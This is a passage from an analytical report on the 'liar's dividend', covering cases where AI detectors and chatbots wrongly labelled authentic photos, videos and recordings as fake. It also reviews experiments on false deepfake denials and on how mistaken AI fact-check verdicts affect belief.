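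**The photograph from October 2023.** The tool's role is less clear in this earlier case. Official Israeli accounts posted a picture of what Israel said was the burnt corpse of a baby killed by Hamas, and the detector AI or Not labelled it AI-generated. The security company Adversa AI names a post by the commentator Jackson Hinkle as the first to spread the result. Adversa suspected that the screenshot of the result was fake, because it carried an old date and the new version of the website no longer showed dates on images. But 404 Media's *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors* reported that the detector was giving this verdict on the photograph.

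Farid told 404 Media that the picture showed no signs of AI generation, though his finding couldn't confirm whose body it showed or how the person had died. On 13 October an X user suggested in a community note, preserved in the Birdwatch Archive (2023), that the tool had reacted to a pixelated label in the picture. According to the note, the tool could no longer reach a verdict once the pixels were removed. If so, an attempt to hide a detail had made the whole photograph look synthetic. The user invited readers to repeat the test, but the explanation still rests on one anonymous account.

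The claim that this picture was AI-made seems to have begun with the tool, though some people distrusted such material before then. Israel and President Biden had said that Hamas beheaded 40 babies, no public evidence had appeared, and the White House had withdrawn the statement. Someone who already doubted the Israeli government could now cite the tool's result for a specific file.

### An authentic recording of a forced confession

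The Myanmar case shows that viewers can have good reason to reject what someone says in an authentic recording. In early 2021, weeks after a military coup, an army-run television channel broadcast a confession by Phyo Min Thein, the detained former chief minister of the Yangon region. He said he had given money and gold to Aung San Suu Kyi, the leader the army had overthrown. People who knew him thought the voice was wrong. The historian Thant Myint-U, who had met him dozens of times, said it didn't sound like him at all.

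Viewers ran the video through Deepware, an online detector, which put the chance of a deepfake at about 90%. KrASIA's *Did Myanmar’s military deepfake a minister’s corruption confession?* confirms that people widely shared such results. It also quotes Sam Gregory of WITNESS, who warned against judging such an important video on a detector's score, especially from compressed, low-resolution copies. He thought Phyo Min Thein had more likely read a statement under threat. In Coconuts' *Is this guy for real?*, Gregory attributed the small visual flaws to compression.

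MediaCommons' *Deepfakes claims, deepfake detection and the forensic mindset* later described the detectors' results as erroneous. They probably were, but the evidence is weaker than for the Gaza photographs, where an agency had the originals. Gregory himself had raised the possibility that the broadcaster kept the quality low to hide digital fakery.

If he was right about the coercion, viewers who rejected the confession reached a sound conclusion for the wrong reason. The deepfake theory could also have distracted them from the likelier abuse, that the army had forced a prisoner to incriminate an ally. Most of the people who shared the score surely did so in good faith. They had good reasons to distrust a military government, and the score seemed to confirm their suspicion.

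### A minister cites Gemini

The clearest case of an official using a chatbot's verdict came from Venezuela in September 2025. Donald Trump announced that US forces had killed 11 people in an attack on a boat in the Caribbean, and posted video of the strike. The same day Freddy Ñáñez, Venezuela's communications minister, wrote on X that Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, had given Trump an AI-made video as "proof". Ñáñez then posted what appeared to be Gemini's analysis of the video.

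According to Gizmodo's *Venezuela Claims Trump’s Video of Strike Against Suspected Drug Smugglers Is AI*, the posted text called it "highly likely" that AI had created the video. The reasons given were that the explosion looked like a simplified animation, the water looked stylised, and the word "UNCLASSIFIED" and a watermark were typical of AI content. But a military might well put such a marking on footage it releases. NewsNation's *Venezuelan official questions validity of recent US strike, citing AI* independently describes the same posts. Both outlets say only that the analysis appears to come from Gemini. The minister certainly cited the chatbot, but it is unknown how he worded his question or whether he suspected a fake before he asked.

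Evidence of the strike soon came from people with no reason to help Washington. The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *Relatives, friends confirm identities of Venezuelan men killed in US strike* reports that relatives and neighbours in the coastal community of San Juan de Unare confirmed to the independent Venezuelan outlet El Pitazo that 11 men had died. The interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, had also said that the footage appeared to be AI-generated. But in the week after the strike he told state television that the Americans had "openly confessed to killing 11 people", according to Baird Maritime's *Venezuelan minister alleges*, and he denied that the dead belonged to the gang Trump had named. These accounts confirm the attack without authenticating every frame of the video, and they leave little reason to think that the US government invented the strike with AI.

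Chesney and Citron describe a liar who uses a denial to escape blame, and this case fits that pattern badly. The video showed US forces killing people from Venezuela in an attack that Gizmodo considered almost certainly illegal. If the footage was authentic, it was potential evidence against the United States. Calling it fake let Ñáñez accuse Rubio of deceiving the president, but it undermined the complaint Cabello later made. Ñáñez may also have believed Gemini's answer.

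X users asked Grok about the same video. One reply listed "stylized explosions and unnatural water effects" as signs of AI and added that Venezuelan officials had called the footage fake. Those officials included a minister who had relied on Gemini. Grok's reply therefore repeated a government claim that rested on Gemini's answer, though to a reader the two tools seemed to have reached the same view separately.

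### Voice recordings

A disputed verdict on recorded speech is harder to overturn because a fact-checker may have no street or room to identify. In 2023 Palanivel Thiagarajan, a minister in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, said that two leaked clips of his voice were fabricated, and journalists had several laboratories test them. The AI Incident Database reproduces some of the results. Reality Defender called the first clip "very likely fake", partly because several words were lost. Another team found that the clip's opening segment matched authentic speech but that the match then weakened, possibly because of noise. Reality Defender judged the second clip likely authentic, contrary to the minister's claim.

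The verdict on the first clip could be correct or a false accusation. The denial also came before these tests, so the tool didn't prompt it.

Politicians can deny a recording without any help from a tool, and in two such disputes the forensic results leaned against the denial. In Trinidad and Tobago, the Tobago leader Farley Augustine called a leaked conversation "foolishness", and then opposition leader Kamla Persad-Bissessar called it "fake news". A consultant who analysed the clip reported a 2% chance that it was AI-generated, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian. In 2026 the Michigan state senator Jeremy Moss said that a recording attributed to him was manipulated or fabricated. Specialists working for The Washington Post found no evidence of either but couldn't establish who had recorded it, according to a report republished by Jewish World Review.

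None of these audio cases combines a recording known to be authentic, a tool that wrongly called it fake, and a person who used that verdict to deny it was real. Detection specialists can also decline to give a verdict, as they did with a Sudanese walkie-talkie recording described in Tech Policy Press' *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*.

### False watermark results in 2026

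Watermark checks can also wrongly flag real files as AI-generated. In *Warning*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Schenk (2026) reports that Gemini gave contradictory answers about whether one video carried Google's SynthID watermark. He investigated using a Gemini-generated picture of a robot, an ordinary phone photograph of a fact-checker, and a short video of each. He opened four chats, uploaded one real and one generated file to each in varying order, and asked about the watermark after each upload.

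Each time Schenk asked about a second file, Gemini repeated its result for the first. It therefore reported an AI watermark in a real photograph uploaded after the AI-generated robot, and reported none in a generated file uploaded after a real one. Schenk's colleagues reproduced the fault with other files. He suspected that the watermark detector worked but that the chatbot mixed up its results. On 16 July Google told Lead Stories that it had fixed the problem, and further tests seemed to confirm this.

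A careful user might first test the tool by uploading a known AI image. Because of the fault, the tool would then have wrongly called the next genuine picture fake.

In October 2026, Google's SynthID detector labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who had posted them said that they weren't (Full Fact, 2026). Full Fact calls the images "apparently real". That caution is reasonable, because politicians have an interest in denying that they used AI, and editing software can apply it without the user noticing. But Google updated the detector after Full Fact's investigation, which suggests that the complaint had some substance.

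Unlike politicians who falsely dismiss real evidence as AI-generated, these politicians had to deny using AI after a tool labelled their photographs as AI-generated. An honest denial sounds the same as a dishonest one. If voters have learned that politicians falsely blame AI and that a watermark is strong evidence, a politician with a genuine photograph may find it hard to persuade them.

### How often disputed media turns out to be real

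The best available count of such disputes comes from WITNESS, whose Deepfakes Rapid Response Force brings together forensic specialists to assess suspected deepfakes for journalists and fact-checkers. In a comment to Meta's Oversight Board, WITNESS (2026) reported that about one-third of the cases the Force had analysed involved authentic media falsely labelled as AI-generated.

The comment gives no total and doesn't say who applied the false labels. They could have come from detectors, politicians with something to hide or ordinary users, so the share that began with a tool must be between zero and one-third. In a case from the country of Georgia, a video used as evidence in proceedings against protesters was suspected of involving AI because parts of it were blurred and a red circle marked a key area. According to Tech Policy Press' *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*,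 the Force's experts explained that these were standard edits. A false accusation could have helped the defendants in that case, unlike in Gaza, where it hurt the people in the photographs.

Without the total number of cases, readers can't tell how precise the share is. If the Force had analysed 40 cases, about 13 would have involved authentic media, and the 95% confidence interval for the share would be roughly 19–49%. With 400 cases, the interval would narrow to about 29–38%.

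Selection is a bigger problem than sample size. WITNESS's *Expression of interest*, a form for people who want to join the Force, says that the Force takes "some of the most difficult" cases. Journalists don't need to send it an obvious fake or a photograph that a reverse image search has already confirmed. The one-third figure therefore describes hard cases and can't be used as the share of real items among everything people check.

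A newsroom with a similar caseload can use the figure to help judge how far to trust a detector. Suppose that exactly one-third of the files are authentic and the rest are fake. If a detector flags 90% of the fakes and 5% of the real files, only about 3% of the files it flags would be real. But hard cases tend to involve compression, blur or unfamiliar formats. If the detector flagged only 60% of the fakes and 40% of the real files in such cases, a quarter of the flagged files would be real.

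Published incidents are even less useful for estimating frequency. Fact-checkers write about false verdicts that many people have seen and rarely report that a detector correctly cleared a photograph, which makes errors look more common than they are. But fact-checkers also need to prove the verdict wrong, which has the opposite effect. AP and AFP had their photographers' records, the café had other pictures of the same visit, and Full Fact could compare the Glasgow photograph with other images of the fire. A witness who films something alone on a phone may have nothing comparable, so if a tool wrongly calls that video fake, the error may never be counted.

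## Experiments on whether denying real evidence pays

Published cases can't show whether a denial worked, because nobody knows what the same audience would have thought if the accused person had said nothing. Researchers can test this in an experiment by showing all participants the same genuine evidence, randomly varying the accused person's reply and comparing the participants' answers.

Schiff and colleagues ran the largest set of such experiments, five preregistered studies with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. They used real scandals in which four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made offensive remarks, mostly about race, gender or identity. The researchers invented the politicians' replies and told participants so at the end.

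The experiments tested two kinds of false denial. One appeals to general uncertainty. Williamson, in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, quotes its key line, "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". The other is a partisan attack, in which the politician blames opponents for the story and appeals to loyal supporters.

### Denying a written report

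In Studies 1 and 4, participants either watched a roughly ten-second clip of the remarks or read a transcript of it. The politician then stayed silent or issued one of the two denials. Participants rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined these ratings into one index. The table gives the gain in support from each denial compared with silence, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary).

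| Study | Evidence | Appeal to uncertainty | Partisan attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (February 2021) | Text | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 1 (February 2021) | Video | no significant gain | no significant gain |
| 4 (November 2022) | Text | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 4 (November 2022) | Video | no significant gain | 0.14 |

In Study 1, 44% of those who read the transcript and no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% after a denial. In Study 4, the share fell from 58% to about 49%. Schiff and colleagues pooled the four studies that used silence as the comparison and found average gains against text of 0.17 for the appeal to uncertainty and 0.21 for the partisan attack. Political psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 medium-sized.

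The denials also raised support outside the politician's own party. The partisan attack raised it by 0.28 among members of that party and by 0.17 among members of the opposing party, which the researchers had not expected. But members of the opposing party moved, on average, only from strongly disagreeing that they would support the politician to disagreeing, which can't win a politician many votes.

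The results are mixed on whether the denials worked because people believed them. In Studies 1, 2 and 4, the denials had no significant effect on agreement with statements such as "I believe the story about the politician". That wording is ambiguous once the politician has replied, because "the story" could mean the scandal or the claim of misinformation. In Study 5, the researchers asked whether the politician "really said" the offensive words. Among participants who saw no reply, 44% thought so, compared with 36% after the appeal to uncertainty and 35% after the partisan attack. This question is clearly better, but the researchers had preregistered a different measure, the change in each person's belief, before coming to prefer this one, so the result needs repeating.

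Chesney and Citron worried about public trust more broadly, but neither denial reduced general trust in the media compared with silence. Trust had little room to fall, since only 23–33% of participants in the silence groups trusted the media. One denial in one survey is also little exposure compared with years of hearing politicians dismiss the news as fake.

### Denying a video

Three of the four tests against video showed no significant gain, but they can't rule out a small one. The groups that watched a video had about 420 people each in Study 1 and about 715 in Study 4, so a gain of 0.1 could easily go undetected.

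Schiff and colleagues also point out that the text and video denials made different claims. Politicians facing a transcript said the story was false and misleading, while those facing a video said it was a deepfake, which means someone must have made one. Some of the gap between text and video may therefore come from the deepfake claim being less plausible.

The one gain against video, for the partisan attack in Study 4, has several possible explanations. The researchers ran that study just after the 2022 elections, when party feeling may have been stronger. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had also fallen from 22% to 8% since Study 1, and the two studies recruited people through different survey companies. In a later commentary, *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) took the result as a sign that false deepfake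 claims might work better as awareness grows. That is plausible, but greater awareness should also help an appeal to uncertainty, which gained nothing against video in the same study.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, tested the idea again in early 2024. They showed each participant, recruited in Germany, a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring their words, either a Republican from Texas or a Democrat from Connecticut. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. After the researchers removed careless answers, 182 participants remained, of whom 63% were students.

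Participants rated the politician's leadership ability on five scales, such as incompetent to competent. They also rated the video from 1 (not technically manipulated) to 7 (technically manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | After an apology | After a false deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership, Texas politician | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Leadership, Connecticut politician | 3.01 | 4.07 |
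| Video manipulated, Texas politician | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| Video manipulated, Connecticut politician | 3.32 | 4.12 |

The false claim moved viewers of the Texas clip from undecided to leaning towards "manipulated", and viewers of the Connecticut clip from leaning towards "genuine" to undecided. So a politician's unsupported claim can make people doubt a real video, at least when they have never heard of the politician and have no other information. As in the American studies, the claim didn't lower trust in the media.

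Unfamiliarity may explain part of the difference from the American results. Grohmann and colleagues note that half of the videos in the earlier studies were somewhat familiar to participants, and people tend to believe what they have seen before. One of the scandals in those studies involved comments by Todd Akin, a former congressman, that both parties had condemned. Claiming that a scandal this well known was a deepfake would convince few people who remembered it.

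### An apology is a low bar

The leadership ratings in the German experiment differed by about one standard deviation, far more than any gain in the American studies. But Grohmann and colleagues had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so the gap could mean that the lie helped, that the apology hurt, or both. The apology might have hurt because a politician who apologises for appearing drunk at work confirms the failing that the leadership questions measure.

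The study's own analysis suggests that the belief that the video was manipulated accounts for only 0.20 of the total difference of 1.22 points. Even that estimate assumes that the doubt came first and improved people's view of the politician. Some participants may have liked the politician's reply and then become readier to call the video fake.

In Study 3, which had 2,996 participants and used only written reports, Schiff and colleagues compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology. The appeal to uncertainty produced 0.10 standard deviations more support. It also left trust in the media 0.12 lower, although this may only be because an apology raises trust by confirming that the reporters were right.

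Study 3 also included a plain denial, in which the politician rejected the story without mentioning misinformation. The appeal to uncertainty significantly beat the apology and the plain denial did not, but this doesn't establish that mentioning misinformation makes a denial more effective. In the direct comparison, the appeal to uncertainty gained 0.06 more than the plain denial (p = 0.167), which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.15. Mentioning misinformation may therefore add nothing, or nearly as much as some of the gains over silence.

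### What a fact-check can undo

In Study 2, some participants read the appeal to uncertainty and then a fact-check that rejected it. The fact-check reduced the politician's gain over silence from 0.08 standard deviations to almost nothing. Williamson describes this as effectively eliminating the liar's dividend. That is true of Study 2, but the fact-check had little to remove, because the gain of 0.08 was only borderline significant and less than half the size of the gains from the same denial in Studies 1 and 4.

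The participants also read the fact-check straight after the denial. Outside a survey, many people who hear a denial never see a fact-check, and Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that some people don't look for fact-checks or don't trust the organisations that publish them.

*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) examined the opposite situation, in which an innocent politician faces a fabricated scandal. In an experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged the politician's reputation, while fake text did not. Journalists' fact-checks could reduce the damage. Fact-checks may also help against false denials, provided that the fact-checker can establish whether the recording is real.

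### A false denial in Sudan

A real audience was much less forgiving than the survey participants. In July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed on X that a leaked recording of him and two other men discussing the 2018 revolution and its leaders was AI-generated. He argued that anyone could now imitate a voice. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) reports that investigations found the recording authentic.

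Mohamed sorted 105 of the most-liked comments under the post by whether they trusted it. Of these, 91.4% distrusted it, 2.9% were uncertain, 1.9% (two comments) trusted it, and the rest were irrelevant or indifferent. Many commenters thought that AI could not have produced the recording. One pointed to the satnav in the background and the moments when voices overlapped. Others told Ardol to stand by his words or said that people had long known his character.

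The 2% figure is not a success rate for false denials. Sorting by likes favours the majority view and the sharpest jokes, and people who comment on a politician's post tend to be more political than those who only read it. Mohamed also removed comments containing profanity. Most importantly, the comments don't show what the same people thought of Ardol before he posted, or what they would have thought if he had kept quiet. If the denial had moved some opponents from strong to mild disapproval, as the denials did in the American studies, their comments could still have counted as distrusting.

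The commenters' distrust also wasn't a reliable sign that they could tell real recordings from fake ones. Mohamed also analysed 106 comments on a post in which an Israeli news presenter shared an AI-generated recording of Sudan's army chief as genuine. Of these, 82.1% expressed distrust, mostly because the commenters distrusted the presenter or disagreed with the post's account of the war. Only about a tenth of the reasons Mohamed identified concerned AI. People were right to reject both posts, but they may have done so largely because they disliked the people who wrote them.

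Another false claim in the same country did better than Ardol's denial and, unlike his, told many people something they wanted to hear. Early in the war, supporters of the Sudanese army said that Hemedti, the leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that videos of him alive were AI-generated. Mohamed cites a survey by the fact-checking organisation Beam Reports, in which 47.4% of the 378 people who had heard the rumour and later seen a video of him distrusted the video or were unsure about it. The survey can't separate the effect of the AI claim from that of other stories in circulation, including one about a twin.

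### The case against the liar's dividend

Sceptics can draw a strong argument from these experiments. Politicians denied true reports long before deepfakes existed, so deepfakes matter only if they increase the benefit of lying. In the one direct comparison, a claim of misinformation had no significant advantage over a plain denial. Schiff and colleagues concede that today's liars may gain no more than earlier ones did. Deepfakes should help liars most when the evidence is a video, yet three of the four video tests showed no gain over staying silent.

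The positive results also come from conditions that favoured the denial. Participants saw it at almost the same time as the scandal, and in most of the studies nobody contradicted it. Schiff and colleagues call this timing a "best-case scenario" and say it may overstate the effect in real life, where fact-checks and further reports follow. The politicians had also left office, so rating them more kindly had no consequences for the participants.

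A politician's denial may also be unnecessary for the people most willing to accept it, because they may already think the video is fake. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, found that people often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal.

Viewers who accept a denial may still hold the video against the person in it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports three preregistered experiments in which participants watched a deepfake of someone admitting guilt, which made them think the person guiltier. Some were first warned that the video was fake. The warning weakened the effect but did not remove it, even among participants who said they believed it. PsyPost's *deepfake videos degrade political reputations even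 when viewers realize they are* describes similar harm to politicians, most of which faded within a week. These participants watched deepfakes rather than genuine videos, but the results suggest that a liar who persuades the public that a genuine video is fake might not repair much of the damage.

This argument is convincing for written reports, where a plain denial was always available, but weaker for recordings. Grohmann and colleagues point out that before deepfakes, a politician caught on video could not realistically deny that the incident had happened. Calling the video a deepfake gives the politician an explanation for it that a plain denial does not, and none of these experiments compared the two replies to the same video. Plain denials may also work better than they once did because the public has learned to doubt what it reads, a possibility that Schiff and colleagues raise but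 couldn't test.

In the experiments on deepfaked confessions, a general warning that deepfakes exist didn't make participants more likely to say that the video was fake, but it did make them judge the person in it less guilty. A politician who reminds the public about deepfakes might benefit in the same way, without convincing anyone that a particular recording is fake.

The experiments are too old to settle whether denying real video evidence pays. Williamson notes that Schiff and colleagues collected their data before deepfakes became widespread, and the German experiment is from early 2024. AI video has become far more realistic since then, so a false claim that a real clip is AI-generated should sound more plausible now than it did to the participants.

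### Denials with outside support

None of these experiments tested a denial supported by AI analysis, like the one Venezuela's communications minister made when he posted Gemini's apparent analysis of the boat-strike video. The politicians in the studies offered only their own word, so the results can't show whether a detector wrongly labeling real evidence fake makes a lie more persuasive.

In the closest experiment, *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) showed 788 Dutch participants a real video of the European commissioner Frans Timmermans promoting the Green Deal, the EU's climate programme. Some then read a fabricated fact-check saying that the video contained inaccurate claims, while others read one saying that the climate lobby had used AI to fake Timmermans's words. A control group read neither, and other participants saw a fact-check only three days later.

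Both fact-checks made the video seem less credible, and the effect was still there after three days. Participants found the deepfake accusation less believable than the milder one, yet it reduced the video's credibility about as much. An accusation can evidently raise doubts even when people don't find it very convincing. Neither fact-check changed support for the Green Deal.

The evidence for the deepfake version is a little weak. Participants who read it rated the video significantly lower than two of the three groups that had not yet seen any fact-check, but Hameleers and Marquart report no significant difference from the third. Two of those three groups also differed significantly from each other, although all three had seen the same material at that point. More importantly for the liar's dividend, Timmermans had done nothing scandalous and nobody in the experiment was trying to escape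 blame. A fact-check also gives reasons and appears to come from a journalist, whereas a detector gives only a number.

In theory, the score should matter a good deal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the liar's dividend as a probability, namely the chance a reasonable person would give that a genuine recording is fake. It works this out for an unsigned recording that a detector has cleared, and the same reasoning covers one that a detector has wrongly flagged. Take again the detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real items, with 2% of the items fake:

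| What the audience knows about a genuine recording | Chance it should give that the recording is fake |
|---|---|
| No detector result | 2% |
| The detector cleared it | 0.2% |
| The detector flagged it | 27% |

If the audience gave a lying politician's word no weight, an AI system's false flag would give the politician more than 13 times as much room for doubt as that word alone. The calculation can't show whether real audiences would react more strongly, by treating the flag as proof, or less strongly, because it came from a politician under suspicion.

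An experiment could test whether a detector's false "fake" verdict helps a politician who denies real evidence. Four groups would watch or hear the same authentic recording of a scandal. One would see no reply, another the politician's denial, another the detector's verdict, and the last both the denial and the verdict. Comparing the last group with the denial-only group would show how much the verdict adds to the denial's effect, and the verdict-only group would show whether the verdict helps the politician even without a denial. Voice recordings would be a sensible place to start, because several of the real disputes involve them and neither the American studies nor the German one tested a denial against sound alone.

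## Experiments on what a false verdict does to belief

When a chatbot wrongly calls a true headline false, some readers stop believing the headline. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) measured how many. The researchers showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. In both sets of participants, one group saw only the headlines, another also saw ChatGPT's opinion of each claim, and a third could click to reveal that opinion. The researchers later added a group that saw fact checks written by people.

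The model was ChatGPT 3.5. It labeled three of the 20 true headlines true, four false and 13 uncertain. It labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and two uncertain. These accuracy figures are now out of date, but people's reactions to the verdicts are still informative.

Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false was 12.75 percentage points lower among participants who had to see its opinion than among those who saw only headlines (95% confidence interval 7–19). Because there were only four, the result may depend on which headlines ChatGPT got wrong.

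Belief in the two false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about rose by 9 points, perhaps because readers took "unsure" to mean that the claim might be true. DeVerna and colleagues report no significant change in belief for the 13 true headlines it was unsure about. This complicates the case for abstention, since a tool that declines to judge may avoid reducing belief in true material but make fakes somewhat more credible.

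Overall, ChatGPT's opinions didn't help participants tell true headlines from false ones, while the human fact checks did. But the human fact checks were always right, so the comparison doesn't show that people trust human checkers more than machines.

One group could choose whether to click for ChatGPT's verdict, much as people choose whether to ask a chatbot in ordinary life, but its results are harder to interpret. Participants who clicked were 17 points less likely than those who didn't to believe true headlines that ChatGPT had wrongly rejected, but 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that it had correctly rejected. The verdicts are very unlikely to have caused the second difference, so the people who clicked probably differed from the others to begin with.

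### A newer model with web search

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) ran two similar studies with GPT-5.1, which could search the web. They built one assistant with left-leaning sources and instructions and another with right-leaning ones. The 705 American participants rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each one with an assistant, and rated it again. The assistants correctly labelled 80–91% of true headlines, depending on the assistant and the study.

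| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, study 1 | Change in trust, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong "false" verdict lowered trust by about a quarter of the scale's range, two to four times as far as a wrong "true" verdict moved it. "Unverifiable" verdicts lowered trust in false headlines, the reverse of what DeVerna and colleagues found, and had no consistent effect on trust in true ones.

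These effects look larger than those from ChatGPT 3.5, but the method may explain much of the difference. Participants had to talk to the assistant, could see its sources, and re-rated the same headline right afterwards, which made the researchers' aim fairly obvious. No control group re-rated the headlines without an assistant.

Participants mostly followed the assistants regardless of politics, although in the first study a correct "true" verdict raised trust slightly less when both the headline and the assistant seemed politically distant from the participant. A false verdict might therefore persuade people who would dismiss the same claim from a political opponent, though most of the verdicts in these studies were correct.

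True headlines still gained trust from the checks on average. In the first study, they would have gained about half a point on average even if the assistant had called only 80% of them true and the rest false.

### Labels that read "AI-generated"

Readers seem to know that an AI-generated text can be true. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed nearly 2,000 Americans 16 headlines each, some written by people and some by ChatGPT. In one condition, they labelled half of the human-written headlines as AI-generated. This mislabelling lowered perceived accuracy by about 2 percentage points and willingness to share by 3.6, with similar drops for true and false headlines.

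Across the experiment, AI labels lowered headline ratings by 2.66 points, while "false" labels lowered them by 9.33. The researchers put the "false" label only on headlines that really were false, so the comparison can't show how much a wrong "false" label would lower the rating of a true one. The AI labels did not reduce trust in unlabelled headlines or in the news generally.

A second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the US and Britain, tested why the label lowers belief. When Altay and Gilardi explained that a journalist had written the article and AI had only polished it, the label had no significant effect. When they explained that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, the effect was about as large as with no explanation. Readers apparently assume the label means that AI did all the work. If the same is true of pictures, a vague AI label on a slightly retouched news photograph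 could reduce belief in it when a more exact label would not.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found a similarly small effect in a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC page. A line attributing the article to ChatGPT lowered its perceived accuracy by 4.1% of the scale's range, but didn't change support for the policy or general concern about misinformation. Hameleers and Marquart likewise found no change in policy support in their Dutch experiment.

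An AI label should reduce belief more when it is applied to a photograph offered as evidence, because it implies that no camera recorded the scene. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. However, every image was AI-made and misleading, so the labels were correct.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) used a more varied set of images with 1,354 people. Participants became more hesitant to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI images, and more willing to believe false claims that came with human-made images. In both cases, they seem to have treated information about how a picture was made as a sign of whether the claim beside it was true.

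### Better judgement or more suspicion

A warning can reduce belief in fakes simply by making people doubt everything, or by improving their ability to tell true from false, which researchers call "discernment". DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment as the share of true items people believe minus the share of false items they believe. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* distinguishes it from response bias, a tendency to call things real or fake regardless of what they are.

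Suppose people see 100 true and 100 false items, and a warning halves the number of false items they believe:

| | True items believed | False items believed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| After it, if judgement improves | 70 | 15 | 55 |
| After it, if suspicion grows | 55 | 15 | 40 |

A study that showed people only false items would record the same success in both cases.

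General campaigns against misinformation seem to reduce belief in both false and true claims. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 study in which 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong saw mock Facebook posts containing fact checks, media literacy tips or news about misinformation. They then rated the accuracy of other claims on a four-point scale. In the United States, most of the posts lowered belief in false claims, by 0.14–0.37 points, but most also lowered belief in true ones, by 0.10–0.13 points.

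In the United States, only the fact checks improved discernment. In Poland, news about misinformation worsened discernment when it gave no context on how common misinformation is. In Hong Kong, none of the posts had a significant effect.

A consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, suggests that such general scepticism may partly be an artefact of study design. For example, people may become more suspicious when a study shows them more false items than true ones. That explanation doesn't fit the results of Hoes and colleagues well, since they asked about three true claims and two false ones.

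### A false label on a real video

Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky tested a false label on real footage in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In their second and third experiments, some participants watched a deepfaked confession, while others watched an actor deliver the same script in an unedited video. In one script a local official admitted to taking a bribe, and in the other a vegan influencer admitted to eating meat. Some participants first read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". The table gives the share who judged the person guilty because of what the video showed.

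| Video | No warning | Warned that it was a deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Official, real | 89.7% | 65.8% |
| Official, deepfake | 86.5% | 47.1% |
| Influencer, real | 83.3% | 78.9% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 87.5% | 56.0% |

The false label reduced reliance on the official's real video by 24 percentage points. The groups had fewer than 40 people each, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 6 to 42 points. The label reduced reliance on the influencer's real video by 4 points, with an interval from a 19-point fall to a 10-point rise, and didn't make people significantly more likely to think that video was fake. Most people in both cases still relied on the real footage.

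The warning lowered belief in the deepfakes more, by about 39 and 32 points. Warned participants who thought a deepfake was fake cited something in the video, such as a visual flaw, more often than they cited the warning. They may have checked the warning against what they saw, and the real videos had fewer flaws to confirm it. If so, real videos would lose some of this protection as deepfakes improve, because looking flawless would no longer make a video seem likely to be real. The protection would also be weaker for real footage that is blurred or glitchy.

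The general reminder that deepfakes exist made people judge the official less guilty when the video was real, just as it had when the video was a deepfake. For the real video, his average guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.49 on a scale from −3 to 3.

Clark and Lewandowsky caution that people may have kept relying on videos after a warning partly because the official and the influencer were fictional. Participants may have judged them as viewers judge characters in a film, who can be guilty within the story even though it is invented. The same applies to the real videos, which actors had performed. People asked about a real official might take a deepfake warning more seriously.

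Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, also found that a video continued to influence people who had been warned about it. In two experiments with 1,250 people each, a deepfaked witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. Participants who knew from a warning that the video was probably fake still thought the politician guiltier than people who had never seen it. Warned participants also rated a voiceover introducing the witness as less reliable than unwarned participants did. If a false label works in the same way, it could cast doubt on a journalist's commentary as well as on the real video. But these experiments used only deepfakes, and the voiceover was AI-generated too.

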